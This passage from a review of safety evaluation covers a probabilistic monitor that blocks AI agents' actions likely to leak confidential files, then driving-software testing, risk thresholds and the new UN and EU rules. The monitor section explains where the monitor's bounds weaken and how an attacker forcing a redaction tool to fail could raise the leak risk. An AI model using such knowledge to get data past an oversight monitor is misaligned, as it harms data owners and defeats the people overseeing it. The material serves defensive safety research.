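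Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, leaving out those too complex for the exact calculation. They counted an action as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk exceeded a threshold of 20%, 50% or 80%. On the benchmark of shell commands, the ranges across the three thresholds were:

| Method | Unsafe actions blocked | Blocked actions that were unsafe |
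|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-off for each fact | 70% to 94% | 97% to 100% |
| Sampling that assumes independence | 60% to 70% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier sound method | 100% | 97% to 98% |
| New method | 100% | 100% |

The new method averaged 0.2 seconds on this benchmark and 0.3 seconds on the other, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 seconds for Praline. On a third set of problems, about leaks in cryptographic software, it was slower than Praline. The researchers generated the input probabilities for the agent runs at random, and defined "unsafe" by the worst case the method is designed to find. The test is therefore good evidence that the fast calculation stays close to the exact one, but it doesn't measure how many real leaks the monitor would prevent.

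Assuming independence can also make a monitor too cautious. If two files each have a 20% chance of being confidential, the chance that at least one is confidential is 36% if they are independent, but only 20% if they are always confidential together. In a version of the test where all the files were positively correlated, only 61% of the actions that the calculation assuming independence blocked at the 20% threshold were unsafe, compared with 98% for the new method.

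The bound weakens as a run gets longer. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being confidential, the worst-case probability that the result is confidential is 100%, compared with 64% if the chances are independent. The engineer also has to describe in advance how each tool passes on confidential material, which is impractical when agents write and run their own scripts.

The method also assumes that an attacker can't influence how often the tools fail. Someone who discovers what the redaction tool misses could make it fail every time, which would raise the worst-case risk in the example from 30% to 100%. A failure rate measured before attackers adapt may not hold afterwards, and the same is true when pedestrians learn how a car behaves.

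### An outside assessment of driving software

A safety case is usually the manufacturer's own argument, so independent tests are valuable evidence. The University of Michigan group proposed such tests in 2025 and revised the proposal in two papers in October 2026. Liu and colleagues focus on behavioural safety, meaning that a car with no technical faults doesn't create unreasonable risk by the way it reacts to and interacts with traffic. This includes its effect on others, such as whether hard braking causes a rear-end crash or whether staying in a driver's blind spot leads to a dangerous lane change.

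The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, including responding to a cut-in and merging into a roundabout. The group grades the difficulty of each case by how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision, compared with human braking in recorded traffic. It leaves out trivial and impossible cases, tests the difficult ones more densely and runs each case three times. The car fails a skill if it collides even once. The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, uses importance sampling to estimate the crash rate over whole trips.

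Liu and colleagues applied both tests to the open-source software Autoware in simulation. It passed 6 of the 14 skills, including two of these nine:

| Situation | Cases | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle enters the car's lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another vehicle turns left | 99 | 56% |
| Car turns right | 37 | 32% |
| Car merges into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
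| Another vehicle turns right | 72 | 3% |
| Car makes an unprotected left turn | 91 | 3% |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 36 | 0% |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |

The body of the 2025 version gives eight passes, but its abstract and both mentions in the 2026 results give six.

A failure in this test is stronger evidence than a pass. Liu and colleagues select enough cases for what they call 95% confidence, but this figure assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. They assume this over a smaller range when the case is harder, and they set the probability of a hidden failure within that range to zero instead of measuring it. If the 36 cut-in cases had been a random sample, passing them would show only that the collision probability is below about 8%.

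A system can also pass while behaving in ways that put others at risk. Autoware overreacted in 81% of the cut-in cases. Liu and colleagues warn that braking harder or earlier than other drivers expect can cause rear-end crashes. The pass mark, however, depends only on collisions in the test itself.

In the second test, Autoware's estimated crash rate was about a thousand times the human rate, a gap so large that the conclusion doesn't depend on an accurate agent model. Even if the simulated traffic inflated the crash rate tenfold, Autoware would still crash about 100 times as often as people do. An error of that size would matter much more for a car whose estimated rate was close to the human one.

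The group also ran both tests on a physical track, mainly to show that this is feasible. A Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software passed on the two skills tested, one involving a vehicle and the other a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. These results are far too limited to support a claim about the whole operating domain.

### How much risk is acceptable?

An error budget gives a total, but someone still has to decide whether it is low enough. He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose proving that the risk is below a fixed threshold. Embodied AI means AI that controls a physical machine, such as a car or a household robot. They contrast two goals:

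- Deterministic safety means that no scenario in the environment leads to a failure.
- Probabilistic safety means that E[f(s)] < θ, where s is a scenario drawn from the environment, f(s) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and θ is the threshold.

One proposal is for developers to prove a bound on the risk, reduce the remaining risk and then prove a smaller bound. Its proponents argue that deterministic proof is impractical for complex systems because it takes too much computation and makes the system too cautious. They favour statistical methods that sample scenarios directly, because barrier functions and reachable sets require explicit assumptions about the environment. But sampling from a simulator also relies on such assumptions, because every agent model contains them.

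The cited threshold for aircraft is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. For cars, it is a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which half the respondents in a survey found acceptable. An engineer would have to convert this figure into a rate per mile or per hour before testing a car against it.

Setting any threshold above zero means accepting that some people will be hurt. At 10 million trips a day, a limit of one collision per million trips still allows ten collisions a day. A manufacturer could also leave a known fault unrepaired because the total is below the threshold, although the proposal's requirement for continual reduction partly guards against this.

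An average can also hide a serious risk to a small group. If wheelchair users are involved in only 1 in 1,000 encounters but in all the failures, an overall failure probability of one in a million per encounter means 1 in 1,000 for them. Setting a separate limit for each group would prevent this, but showing that the system meets each limit requires data on that group.

Adaptive agents add another difficulty because they respond to how the car drives, whereas the formula assumes that the distribution of scenarios depends only on the environment. A change to the car's driving that reduces risk can therefore invalidate the data used in the previous proof.

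Demanding zero risk doesn't solve these problems, because a claim of zero risk leaves out the chance that people exceed the assumed limits or that the equipment fails. A threshold, by contrast, requires the manufacturer to estimate both. Deterministic requirements are more realistic in a narrow domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires automated valet parking systems to avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in their path in the direction of driving. This is easier for them than for a car on a motorway, because they move at no more than 30 km/h in a parking area.

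### What standards and regulators require

Two voluntary standards address different parts of a safety case. UL 4600 provides methods for assessing the safety case as a whole. ISO 34502 provides a framework for scenario-based testing, aimed at hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. Liu and colleagues criticise both for focusing on faults in the vehicle's own functions, such as sensor failures and perception errors, rather than on the vehicle's effect on surrounding traffic.

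In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements for manufacturers:

- an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life cycle
- test environments, including simulators, that meet strict criteria for credibility
- evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads that the system poses no unreasonable risk
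- continuous monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service
- driving at least as good as that of a competent human driver

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that manufacturers must document a comprehensive safety case. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This lets manufacturers use any of the methods in an error budget, but the authority must judge whether the argument is sound. "Competent human driver" also needs a numerical definition before anyone can compare it with a failure probability.

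The rules take two legal forms, and neither was binding on all manufacturers in early December 2026. Countries implement Global Technical Regulation No. 26 through their own legislation. UN Regulation No. 185 covers vehicle approvals, which participating countries can then recognise. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do.

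National and regional rules are at different stages:

| Place | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022, with up to 1,500 registrations a year for each type under a small-series scheme. The March 2026 amendment opens the way to unlimited numbers, starting with valet parking |
| China | Preparing mandatory standards that build on the UN rules, with more detailed technical requirements |
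| United States | The road safety regulator NHTSA has asked for public comments on the draft UN rules and their relation to future domestic action |

Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the Chinese standards will cover Level 3 systems, which may need a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no driver within their operating domain. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* sets out the American position.

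In one test in the European valet parking rules, an object crosses the car's path in a way that creates a high risk of collision. In another, a vehicle with right of way drives past as the car is about to leave its space. The approval authority sets the pass marks. These tests can reveal a car that doesn't yield, but the other vehicle follows a prescribed course, so they provide little evidence of how drivers would react to the car's hesitation.

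Monitoring after release could fill part of this gap. A manufacturer could record how often drivers cut in, how much space they leave and how often pedestrians step out, and so detect adaptation before the crash rate rises.

### What engineers use in practice

Song and colleagues asked practitioners at one car maker which testing problems matter most. The practitioners named 12, and a second group rated them from 1 to 5. The two highest ratings, both 4.4, went to how end-to-end systems change the testing strategy and how anyone can argue that testing them is complete. In these systems, one learned model handles most of the processing between sensors and driving. The credibility of simulation came next with 4.2. Reusing safety evidence after frequent software updates scored 3.8.

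Besides subset simulation, the company already uses scenario tests based on real driving data. Practitioners also liked a method that calculates the hardest situation a car could still handle, because differences between systems are clearest near that limit. They took seriously a search for clothing patterns that hide pedestrians from a car's camera, because they had seen clothing colour cause similar failures.

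They were less convinced by other approaches. They doubted that camera images with individually altered pixels resemble anything a real sensor would record, or that searching for rule violations produces plausible traffic. They thought methods that chain several generative models were promising but would take a lot of work to fit into existing tools.

A more basic obstacle is that many of the company's scenarios are recordings that engineers can't freely search or modify. Replaying them can't provide the evidence needed to reduce model error, the largest term in the error budget. Practitioners said they were moving towards reactive, closed-loop tests. The review covered only one company, so others may be further ahead.

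Research helps much less with completeness than with finding dangerous scenarios. Of the 17 papers that Song and colleagues selected, 16 were about generating critical scenarios and only one addressed completeness. Its method selects recorded scenarios for each driving skill and generates plausible variations of them. The practitioners found the paper highly relevant, but they still had no agreed way to set a coverage target, measure progress towards it or convert coverage into a claim about safety.
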